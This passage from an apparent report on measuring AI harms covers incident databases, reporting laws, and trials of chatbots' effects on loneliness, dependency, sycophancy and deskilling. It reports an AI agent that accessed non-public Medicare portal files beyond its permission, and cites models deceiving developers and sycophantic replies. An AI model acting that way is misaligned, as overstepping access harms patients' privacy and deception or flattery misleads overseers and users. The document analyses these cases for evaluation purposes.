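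| Size in 2024 | Over 750 | Over 1,500 | 12,883, including hazards |

Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues (2024), who helped to build the OECD monitor, give its figure in *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence*. That figure is about 17 times the one for the AI Incident Database, mostly because the two figures are counts of different things.

Editors of the AI Incident Database give each incident a number and attach all reports about it. If the same system later causes a similar harm in the same way, they can file the new case as a "variant". The number of incidents is a poor measure of how many people were harmed, because one incident can involve a single car crash or thousands of families. For example, Dutch officials wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many of their children went into foster care. The database treats the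 scandal as a single incident. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge the tension between this approach and recording a separate incident for each family.

The OECD monitor works automatically. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. The monitor then takes these steps:

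1. Two language models sort the AI-related events, about 1,000 a day, into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
2. The models classify the individual articles too, and each event takes the most common label among its articles.
3. Another model fills in the type of harm, the severity and other fields from three of the articles.
4. Software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

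The OECD adds articles to an event for only four days. It warns that later articles are likely to become separate events, so a death and the lawsuit that follows a year later could count as two events. The current method dates from November 2024, and until the OECD has recoded all the older cases, a trend that spans that date combines data from two methods.

The older method returned some odd results. When Grobelnik and colleagues searched for incidents connected with Slovenia, one of the two results concerned Microsoft's carbon emissions, because an article had mentioned that the company used more electricity than Slovenia.

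### Agreement between coders

Researchers who recode these cases usually report how often coders agree. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combines 1,901 incidents from the three databases and measures agreement with kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for agreement by chance. Over three runs, kappa between two coders was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk, 0.76 to 0.83 for who suffers the harm, and 0.66 to 0.84 for which organisation deployed the system.

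Language models do slightly worse than people at labelling some fields in incident records. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) studies what companies and governments did after incidents in AIAAIC's database. Three people agreed on 93% of the actions and 90% of the parties involved. GPT-4 Turbo matched their answers for 87% of the actions and 79% of the parties. These percentages do not account for agreement by chance.

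High agreement between coders is useful, but coders who read the same news story can agree on something false, and they may share a rule that inflates the harm. Two coders for *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* assumed the worst case whenever a report did not show whether harm had occurred. When a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they treated the decision as a mistake that had seriously harmed the user, although it may have been the right decision.

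### Why a count is not a rate

The Stanford AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on AI, recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, as Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, report. The count rose by 143% in two years. To see what such a rise means, it helps to split the count into three factors:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

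Only the product is public. In the following made-up example, the count doubles while each use becomes half as harmful.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 400 million |
| Harms per million uses | 10 | 5 |
| Total harms | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share recorded | 10% | 10% |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 |

If journalists reported 10% of 1,000 harms in year 1 and 5% of 2,000 harms in year 2, the incident count would stay at 100 while total harm doubled. Press attention does shift. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some gain share over time, some lose it, and others come and go.

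Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, try to separate the factors for a real case. They ask in how many conversations with American users seeking support about suicide or self-harm an AI system encouraged it or failed to discourage it. The trend looks very different depending on the measure:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
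| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Bad responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Most of the 77 entries were duplicates or general articles about chatbots and suicide. The estimates suggest that the total number of bad responses rose while the average conversation became safer. Mengesha and colleagues put the probability of both at 59%, after allowing for rough errors in their figures.

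The fall from 60% to 33% comes from OpenAI's own test results, not from incident records. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of conversations by taking OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and applying it to every chatbot. They then multiplied by the share of undesired responses in OpenAI's tests, which they put at about 60% until July 2025 and 8% by the end of the year. Dividing undesired responses by conversations therefore gives back the average of those test results. OpenAI ran the tests on deliberately challenging conversations, so both percentages are probably too high for ordinary ones. The estimate also counts undesired responses, which are hazards, and does not show how many people hurt themselves because of them.

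### An agent on a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August, and the Australian government received a report in September. How a coder classifies the case depends mainly on what the files contained.

| Scheme | Files contained patients' records | Files contained no personal information |
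|---|---|---|
| OECD | Incident, if the access violated privacy rights | Hazard, if it could plausibly have led to harm |
| CSET | Harm event, intangible | Harm issue, if harm could reasonably have followed |
| AI Incident Database | Incident | Incident, if editors see a near harm |

Abercrombie and colleagues count a harm as actual only when public sources explicitly state that it occurred. If OpenAI and the government said nothing about the contents of the files, AIAAIC's coders could record a loss of privacy only as potential, even if it had happened to thousands of patients.

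The case can be both a harm and a hazard. If the agent read patients' records, those patients lost some privacy in June and also faced a risk of fraud or embarrassment if the records spread further. An evaluator should record the loss of privacy and the risk separately. Someone who thinks people have an interest in controlling their medical records would count the loss of privacy as a harm. Someone who counts only setbacks to welfare might not, since a patient who never learns of the access and suffers no consequences seems no worse off.

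Reporting delays affect any chart of incidents over time. Suppose 20 incidents occur every month, and the public learns of half of them immediately and the rest three months later. At the end of September, a chart by date of occurrence would show 20 incidents in June and 10 in each later month, which would look like a sudden improvement even though the rate had not changed. A chart by date of report would show a steady 20 a month, but if a fix in July had prevented all further incidents, the chart would still show new reports until September.

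Researchers often have to mix two kinds of date. *Whose Risks Count?* uses the date when harm began if the records give one, and otherwise the date in the database, so the Medicare case could be dated to June or to a later month. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents a reporting format designed for the OECD, with 29 fields. The seven mandatory fields include severity and type of harm, but the date of first known occurrence is optional. Requiring the dates of occurrence, discovery and report would be better.

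Late additions have already changed the AI Index's incident counts. Its 2024 edition reported 123 incidents for 2023, but a year later that figure was 149. The first count for 2024 was 233, which is 56% more than the revised figure for 2023 and 89% more than the original one. The comparison with the original figure is fairer because late additions had not yet raised the 2024 count.

### What drug regulators and airlines do differently

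Drug regulators also rely on incomplete reports. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of suspected side effects and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. But regulators have several tools that AI incident databases mostly lack.

Drug manufacturers have to report serious suspected reactions, often within 15 days, even if nobody has shown that the drug caused them. Assessors then judge the causal link case by case. The Naranjo scale, which Canadian researchers published in 1981, has ten questions, including whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, eased when he stopped, and returned when he resumed, and whether something else could explain it. An evaluator could ask similar questions about the isolated man, such as whether he saw more of his friends in a month without the assistant. In the OECD format, by contrast, the person who submits the report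 decides whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. Paeth and colleagues add that it is sometimes impossible to find out whether a harm would have occurred without the system.

Regulators can also look for unusual patterns without knowing how many people took a drug. One common method is the proportional reporting ratio:

ratio = share of a drug's reports that mention a reaction ÷ share of other drugs' reports that mention it

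If 20 of 200 reports about one assistant mention self-harm, compared with 100 of 5,000 reports about other assistants, the shares are 10% and 2%, and their ratio is 5. In 2001 Stephen Evans and colleagues suggested investigating a drug when the equivalent ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation. A high ratio is a reason to investigate, not a measure of risk, because one famous lawsuit can prompt many similar reports. The method also misses harms that every assistant causes equally. Using it for AI requires every report to name the product, but the OECD format makes that optional.

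Drug regulators calculate actual rates by using prescriptions and health records to find out how many people took a drug. Aviation authorities count departures and flight hours, so they can publish the number of accidents per million flights. Airlines have to report accidents under a fixed definition, and official investigators look for the causes. American pilots can also report near misses confidentially to a scheme NASA has run since 1976, but NASA warns that the reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is.

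Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database with aviation as his model, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes. The database's editors have no equivalent of the number of flights with which to calculate a rate of incidents. Developers know how many people use their products and for how long, so publishing those figures by country and age group would be one of the easiest ways to make incident records more useful. The unit of use would still need to be defined carefully, because a year of conversations doesn't have a clear end as a flight does.

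### Duties to report

Lawmakers have begun to require reports, but mostly for severe or sudden harms. The main duties in October 2026 are:

| Law | Who reports | What | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, or less for deaths and some other cases | Applies from December 2027, for some products August 2028 |
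| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Applies since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Applies from January 2027 |

In May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with a specific duty to report AI incidents, though Illinois has since passed a law creating one. They say the American duties cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. In the EU, reports go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine or publish them. California's emergency services office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Because these requirements are so limited, researchers will still depend mainly on the press for information about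 incidents.

The Medicare case may fall outside all of these duties. If nobody was injured, California's duty applies only in narrow circumstances, such as when a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The EU's duty protects rights under EU law, which Australian patients would not normally have. Even where a duty applies, the deadline generally runs from when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that finds an incident two months late can still report it on time. Developers that monitor their agents poorly also find fewer incidents to report.

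### Why gradual harms seldom appear

The OECD's phrase "series of events" can include gradual harm, but the ways incidents are collected mostly exclude it. Journalists need an event to report, such as a death, an arrest or a lawsuit. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English. The isolated man's year included no such event, and he may not think of it as something to report.

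Editors sometimes record a harm to society as a whole. For example, the AI Incident Database has an entry for claims that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Recording the problem is better than leaving it out, but the entry counts as one incident, the same as a minor car accident. Paeth and colleagues call such cases perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

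More reporting would not solve the problem, because nobody can tell which individual cases the AI caused. Suppose a million people use an assistant for a year, 100,000 of them would have become isolated anyway, and the assistant isolates another 10,000. If all 110,000 sent in a report, the chance that the assistant caused any one case would be about 9%. An assessor who judged each report separately could reasonably reject every one, and would miss all 10,000 people the assistant harmed.

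Drug regulators have faced the same difficulty with common illnesses. Many patients who took the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, were old enough to have heart attacks without it, so a doctor who saw a heart attack in one of them had little reason to blame the drug. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a three-year trial in which 46 patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event, compared with 26 on a placebo. The difference became apparent only after 18 months, and nobody could tell which of the 46 would have stayed well without the drug.

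## Studies of people who use AI for weeks, months or years

Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to test chatbots in trials like the one that exposed the harm from rofecoxib. Their main trials last two to six weeks, longer than most AI evaluations but shorter than the year in which the isolated man drifted away from his friends.

### How acceptable replies can lead to harm

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges his distress and offers a plausible interpretation. But over many sessions, the assistant keeps confirming the same account and tailors its reassurance to the explanations he has accepted before, and he may eventually find it hard to consider any others. Li and colleagues offer this as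 a scenario to investigate and do not claim that it is common.

Harm of this kind is more than the sum of small faults because the order of events matters. Once users trust the assistant, the same advice may persuade them more easily, and their next question depends partly on the last answer. A later reply can also correct an earlier mistake. Media researchers describe a similar process as a reinforcing spiral, in which people choose content that fits their views, the content strengthens those views, and they choose more of it. A social media feed mostly selects from existing posts, while an assistant can write a new argument in response to each objection and, if it has a memory, use what the user told it last month. Li and colleagues hypothesize that this may tighten the spiral.

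Li and colleagues give three reasons why people overlook harms that depend on a history of use. These harms are less noticeable, because anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous reply, but a gradual loss of confidence leaves no comparable evidence. They are difficult to attribute, since a man who becomes isolated while using an assistant may have turned to it because he was already isolated. They are also difficult to measure, because the evaluator has to choose an outcome, a duration and a baseline, and an average can hide a group of people who were harmed. Li and colleagues call underestimating these harms "trajectory neglect". An evaluator makes this mistake if she concludes that a product is safe for prolonged use because reviewers found no unacceptable reply.

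Frequent use of an AI over a long period is not harmful in itself. Someone who practises French with an assistant every evening for a year will probably speak it better. An evaluator therefore has to specify an adverse outcome and show that use contributes to it. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue in *Affective AI Safety* that users may be unable to identify the harm themselves, because prolonged use can change what they notice and care about until they no longer see what they have lost. The paper counts such a change as harm whether or not the user recognises it. If this is right, questionnaires will miss some of the most serious cases. But an evaluator who sets aside users' own judgement needs other evidence that they are worse off. Without it, she could classify any change of taste as harm.

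### Randomised trials

Random assignment largely solves the attribution problem, at least for groups. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large trials, run jointly by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Over four weeks, 981 people sent ChatGPT more than 300,000 messages, about 11 a day each. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured participants' loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

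In the updated results, which Li and colleagues summarise, none of the assignments had a significant effect on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but loneliness may have led them to use it more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than using none.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano asked 183 people to spend 21 days either talking to a companion chatbot or, as a control, playing word games. They found that the chatbot had no significant effect on social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

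A trial this small can easily miss an effect. Psychologists usually express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores vary. An increase in loneliness of 0.1 SD would take someone from being lonelier than 50% of people to being lonelier than 54%. A simple comparison of two groups of about 90 people each reliably detects only differences of 0.4 SD or more.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a larger trial at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In an openly available model, they found a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, such as by expressing emotion or claiming personal experiences. They added or subtracted this pattern to produce five versions of the model, with doses from −1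 (cold and formal) to +1 (intensely friendly). Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions became more attached than people who talked to the relationship-avoiding versions. On a scale of 0 to 100, they reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and 6 points more interest in future AI companionship. Attachment peaked at a dose of about 0.5. The median model released in 2025 behaves like a dose of 0.28, and models have been getting friendlier. Emotional health was the same in both groups, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 SD, and social health differed by 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small average effects over four weeks.

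Kirk and colleagues also classified participants by how their feelings changed over the month. About 23% became sadder at parting from the AI while liking it less, which the researchers interpret as a signal of dependency. They estimate one extra person with this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version, a rise from roughly 21% to 25%. For people who also discussed emotional topics instead of politics, the estimate is one in 11. The evidence for the one in 23 figure is fairly weak, because its p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.05. The four patterns of change also seem to cover everyone, so a slight drift could count as much as a large change. The researchers call the estimate a "number needed to harm", but they have not shown that people with this warning sign ended up worse off.

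For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, depending on the group, and the fourth had no AI. At the end, the group whose AI agreed with them rated its satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 SD. The two groups spent equal time with other people, so an evaluator who relied on a contact diary would have missed the difference.

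This is probably because people started to compare their friends with the AI. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by the AI, while the gap in the sycophantic group was only 0.13 points. In a separate experiment with 500 people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version over the neutral and challenging ones, so a developer that follows users' preferences is likely to choose it too.

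Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the difference was 0.16 SD two weeks after the block ended. The 14-day group also saw more people in person. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, when they would normally have asked an assistant. Emotional state and working hours did not change significantly.

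This result matters because it suggests that an assistant can reduce social contact without offering company, but the evidence is not strong. Zhao and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, and when a study of that size finds a barely significant effect of 0.1, the true effect is often smaller. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those in the 14-day group may have expected to feel better for staying off AI. They earned an $80 bonus for doing so, compared with $5.71 for the others.

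### Benefits, and harm hidden by an average

Other studies have found that chatbots help people. Julian De Freitas and colleagues report that, in a week-long study, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness immediately after use. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues published a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in 210 American adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, scores on a 27-point depression scale had fallen by 6.1 points among those with access to Therabot and by 2.6 points among those on a waiting list. In standard deviations, this difference is far larger than any of the harms in the trials above. However, people on a waiting list know they are missing out, which may slow their recovery. Staff also watched Therabot's conversations for safety problems. A six-week trial of a well-being app called Flourish, with 486 American students,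 also found improvements, including less loneliness.

In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and some of the 30 might have recovered anyway. Still, an evaluator who investigates every suicide that follows a chatbot conversation should take these reports equally seriously, or she will overstate the net harm.

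General-purpose assistants have a weaker record. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had about 2,300 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Around three quarters of those who discussed their health, career or relationships later reported following its advice. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) notes that their well-being did not improve as a result. Conversations can bring short-term relief without lasting benefit. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood after each conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than the others did, but this advantage shrank over the month, and there was no detectable effect on people's health.

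A net effect can also be zero when many people are harmed. Suppose a companion app makes 95% of its users less lonely by 0.05 SD and the other 5% lonelier by 0.95 SD. The average change is

0.95 × (−0.05) + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0

so a comparison of averages would find no effect, even though one user in 20 became much lonelier. Loneliness would vary more widely among users than in the comparison group, but only by about 2%. With 500 people in each group, chance alone often produces a larger difference.

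Researchers can look for the harmed minority in particular groups, such as people who were lonely at the start, but they need to choose the groups in advance. If they test 20 separate groups at the 5% level, they should expect one false alarm even if the product has no effect on anyone.

### Harms too rare for a trial to detect

None of these trials is large enough to say much about rare harms such as psychosis or suicide. A trial that observes 1,000 people for four weeks has an exposure of about 920 person-months (people multiplied by months). If a harm occurs at a constant rate of *r* per person-month, the probability of seeing none in *T* person-months is

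e^(−rT)

This probability is 5% when *rT* = ln 20, which is about 3. A study that records no cases can therefore exclude, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3 ÷ *T*. The table gives this limit for two of the trials and for two larger, hypothetical studies.

| Study | Person-months | Highest rate still possible if no cases occur |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 981 people for four weeks | 900 | 1 in 300 a month |
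| Kirk and colleagues, 2,028 people for four weeks | 1,870 | 1 in 620 a month |
| 2,500 people for a year | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 a month |
| 25,000 people for a year | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 a month |

A product with 100 million users would have about 333,000 cases a month at a rate of 1 in 300, and 1,000 at a rate of 1 in 100,000. A trial of 1,000 people could record no cases at either rate.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that any case in the study would be due to AI. Suppose a certain psychiatric crisis affects 10 people in 100,000 each month anyway, and an assistant raises the rate to 11. The evaluator now has to compare users with non-users. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates at the usual 5% level, each group needs approximately

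7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

person-months. This comes to about 16.5 million, or nearly 1.4 million people in each group for a year. Only developers and national health systems have data on that scale.

Studying more people doesn't always make up for studying them for less time. A million people observed for four weeks contribute more exposure than 25,000 people observed for a year, but if a harm takes six months to develop, the shorter study will miss it. Trials may also have lower rates of harm than ordinary use. Kirk and colleagues, for example, monitored their participants' welfare throughout and limited the conversations to a few minutes a day.

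### Observational studies and labelled transcripts

Researchers can follow people for longer if they do not try to control what those people use. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people seemed to account for part of the link. The long follow-up is valuable, but people chose how much to use the app, so something else could explain the link. For example, a failing marriage might have led someone to use the app more, see fewer friends and become unhappier.

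A study of doctors provides some of the best evidence that using AI can change people's abilities. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. Doctors still performed some colonoscopies without AI after the introduction. In these, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of patients (145 of 648), compared with 28.4% (226 of 795) before the introduction. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

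One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the software and searched less carefully without it. Another is that the patients changed. Even with AI, the detection rate in the second period was 25.3%, below the unaided rate in the first, which could mean that fewer of the later patients had adenomas. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no comparison group of centres without AI. The study does at least measure what doctors did, using an outcome that matters to patients.

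The same technology clearly helps while doctors are using it. In a 2023 review of 21 randomised trials, Cesare Hassan and colleagues found that doctors detected adenomas in 44% of patients when they used AI and in 36% when they did not. If both findings are right, most patients benefit from AI, but those whose doctor has to work without it may be worse off than they would have been before AI was introduced.

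Studies of labelled transcripts can have far larger samples, but they do not measure outcomes. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, working with Anthropic, used a language model to label about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs of potential "disempowerment", where the AI might lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not really their own, or to actions that do not reflect their values. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Users tended to rate conversations with potential for disempowerment more highly than others, which is another reason to doubt that users' approval is a measure of benefit.

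The labels describe a risk visible in the text. Nobody followed up with the users to find out what they believed a month later or whether they regretted anything they did. The rate per conversation also doesn't indicate how many people are affected. If these conversations were spread evenly across users, someone with 1,000 conversations a year would have a 54% chance of having at least one. If a few people account for nearly all of them, most users have none.

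Studies of victims alone have a different limitation, which is that they can't compare harmed users with unharmed ones. Ifländer and colleagues cite an analysis of conversations with users who had suffered bad outcomes, in which more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. This would be strong evidence that sycophancy is dangerous if the figure were much lower for unharmed users, but the analysis didn't include them.

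### When an early measure can replace a late one

No evaluator wants to wait twenty years to learn whether a product was harmful, so researchers look for a surrogate outcome, which is an early measure that can replace a late one. The surrogate has to do more than predict the outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that the whole effect of a treatment on the outcome should pass through it. Writing A for exposure to the product, S for the surrogate and Y for the later outcome, this means

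P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

so once we know someone's surrogate score, knowing whether he used the product tells us nothing more about his later outcome.

An evaluator might use time spent with friends after three weeks as a surrogate for isolation after a year. This surrogate isn't valid if the assistant also affects isolation in another way. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests how that could happen. Their sycophantic AI did not change how much time people spent with others, but it made that time less satisfying. An evaluator who measured only time would have predicted no harm, even though people who enjoy their friends less may eventually see less of them.

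Medicine has a notorious example of such a failure. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to suppress them. In a randomised trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The drugs reduced the irregular heartbeats, which were the surrogate, but also affected the heart in other ways.

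How much users enjoy an AI at first is a poor surrogate even for how much they enjoy it later. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people initially rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session this gap had shrunk to 4 points. Developers commonly train models on people's preferences between single replies, which are also early measures. Anderson and colleagues therefore want companies to offer a mode trained on delayed outcomes, such as less regret and progress towards users' goals. They acknowledge that these outcomes are hard to train on because they arrive late and many other things affect them.

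A surrogate that predicts harm in one setting may not predict it in another. In 2014 Douglas Corley and colleagues analysed about 315,000 colonoscopies and found that each additional percentage point in a doctor's adenoma detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of later cancer. If the same relationship held for the Polish doctors, a fall of 6 points would mean about 20% more cancers among patients examined without AI. But Corley and colleagues compared different doctors, and those with higher detection rates may also be more careful in other ways that prevent cancer. A change in one doctor's rate after starting to use AI may therefore not have the same effect on cancer risk.

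Combining several early measures can help researchers estimate long-term effects. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues tested this on a Californian job-training programme. They used participants' employment in the first six quarters to estimate the effect on employment over nine years, and their estimate was close to the real result. The method requires that the early measures together capture the whole effect, and that they relate to the later outcome in the same way in the new study as in the old data. To use it for isolation, researchers would first need data from a study that measured people's satisfaction, social contact and reliance on AI early on, then followed their friendships for years. Those people would have used older products, so the second requirement would be difficult to meet.

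### What goes wrong in long studies

Participants drop out of long studies. Zhang and colleagues reached only 439 of their original 1,182 participants (37%) a year later. The remaining users would look worse off than users in general if the happiest participants had stopped using the app and ignored the survey, or better off if the unhappiest had.

Drop-out is most damaging when it differs between groups. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey during the main study, but only 74% of the one-day group did. Suppose the 14-day block had no effect and those who left that group were typical of it. Those who completed the survey would still differ by 0.10 SD between groups if the people who left the one-day group had been about 0.4 SD less lonely than those who stayed. That is possible, though nothing suggests it happened. If lonelier people left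 the one-day group instead, the true effect is larger than the estimate. Zhao and colleagues obtained similar results when they gave more weight to participants who resembled those who had left. This is reassuring, but the weighting can only correct for differences they had measured.

The product can change during the study. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model excessively flattering. Participants in a year-long study of ChatGPT would have used several versions, so the result would be an average over all of them. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by using an open model that nobody could update, but it was much smaller than the leading models. A developer could instead give each update to a random half of its users a month before the rest. Researchers could then compare the versions directly, though only over that month.

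People who do not use AI are also becoming hard to find. A third of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI for company or emotional support in the year before it began. If a third of a group meant to be AI-free uses AI as much as the other group, a true effect of 0.15 SD will appear as 0.10 SD. Zhao and colleagues recommend taking AI away from existing users because the pool of non-users is shrinking.

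This approach measures how people recover, not how they were harmed. If the isolated man gave up his assistant for two weeks, he might ring his sister, but he would not regain the friends he had stopped seeing, and that permanent loss would appear in the results as no effect. If his friends now ask assistants for the advice they used to ask him for, blocking only his assistant won't make them call. Researchers could block AI for a whole school or workplace to see what happens when everyone stops, but they would need many schools or workplaces to produce a reliable result.

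### Testing by stage of life

The trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues recruited only adults, in samples meant to represent the adult population. According to a 2025 survey that Williams and Scurrell cite, 72% of American teenagers have used AI companions. Williams and Scurrell argue that developers test their systems as if every user were a typical adult, and propose that independent evaluators test the systems separately for each of six life stages. Their "Lifespan Vulnerability Matrix" lists which of five characteristics ("moderators") make users more vulnerable at each stage.

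| Moderator | What it means | Ages at which it raises the risk | What an evaluator could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution capacity | Understanding what the system is and when it may be wrong | 0–12, 65 and over | Whether users' confidence matches the system's accuracy |
| Self-regulatory capacity | Being able to stop | 13–17, 65 and over | Session length, and how long users take to leave |
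| Skill-formation exposure | Handing over a skill one is still learning | 0–25 | Performance without AI over time |
| Consequence authority | Power to act on a wrong answer | 18 and over | How often users challenge errors |
| Social substitution risk | Replacing people with AI | 8–17, 65 and over | Ratio of AI contact to human contact |

Organising tests this way can reveal gaps. Four of the five moderators are elevated in people over 65, more than at any other stage of life, but most existing rules on age-appropriate design protect only children. A test for a ten-year-old would check whether he follows unsafe instructions, while a test for an 80-year-old widow might check whether she can tell a cloned voice from her grandson's. Williams and Scurrell define coverage as the share of cells in the matrix that have a measuring instrument, a baseline and a threshold for action.

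None of the five moderators has been fully validated. Williams and Scurrell call them hypotheses grounded in developmental science, and acknowledge that nobody has established whether they are independent of one another or how well they can be measured in people who use AI. A developer could therefore report complete coverage while using instruments that measure the wrong things. Williams and Scurrell's conclusion that vulnerability peaks at both ends of life doesn't follow from a count of the moderators, because children under 8 have two elevated moderators, the same number as adults aged 18 to 25.

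Williams and Scurrell say that skill formation is the moderator that most needs testing. Research on adults shows that people remember less when they expect a computer to store information for them, but they say nobody has extended this work to people who are still learning the skill. Some evidence comes from schools, where Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students practise maths with either GPT-4 or only textbooks and notes. Students with an ordinary chat version solved 48% more practice problems correctly than the textbook group, but did 17% worse in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results even more and largely removed the loss in the exam. The experiment covered only a few lessons, so it doesn't show whether such losses last or grow over years of schooling.

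The Polish colonoscopy study raises doubt about the other half of this hypothesis, that handing over a skill one has mastered mainly saves effort. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, yet their unaided detection rate apparently fell within months. Williams and Scurrell's matrix treats skill formation as a concern only up to age 25, although they mention that older people need practice to maintain their abilities. An evaluator would do better to test unaided performance at every age.

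Comparing age groups also mixes the effects of age with those of generation. Someone who is 70 in 2026 first used a chatbot late in life, while someone who turns 70 in 2086 may have used one since primary school. If evaluators find in 2026 that older people trust AI too readily, the cause could be ageing or unfamiliarity with AI, and only ageing would still affect the next generation at 70. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to follow people born in different decades as they grow older.

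## Models and expert estimates of harms that have not yet occurred

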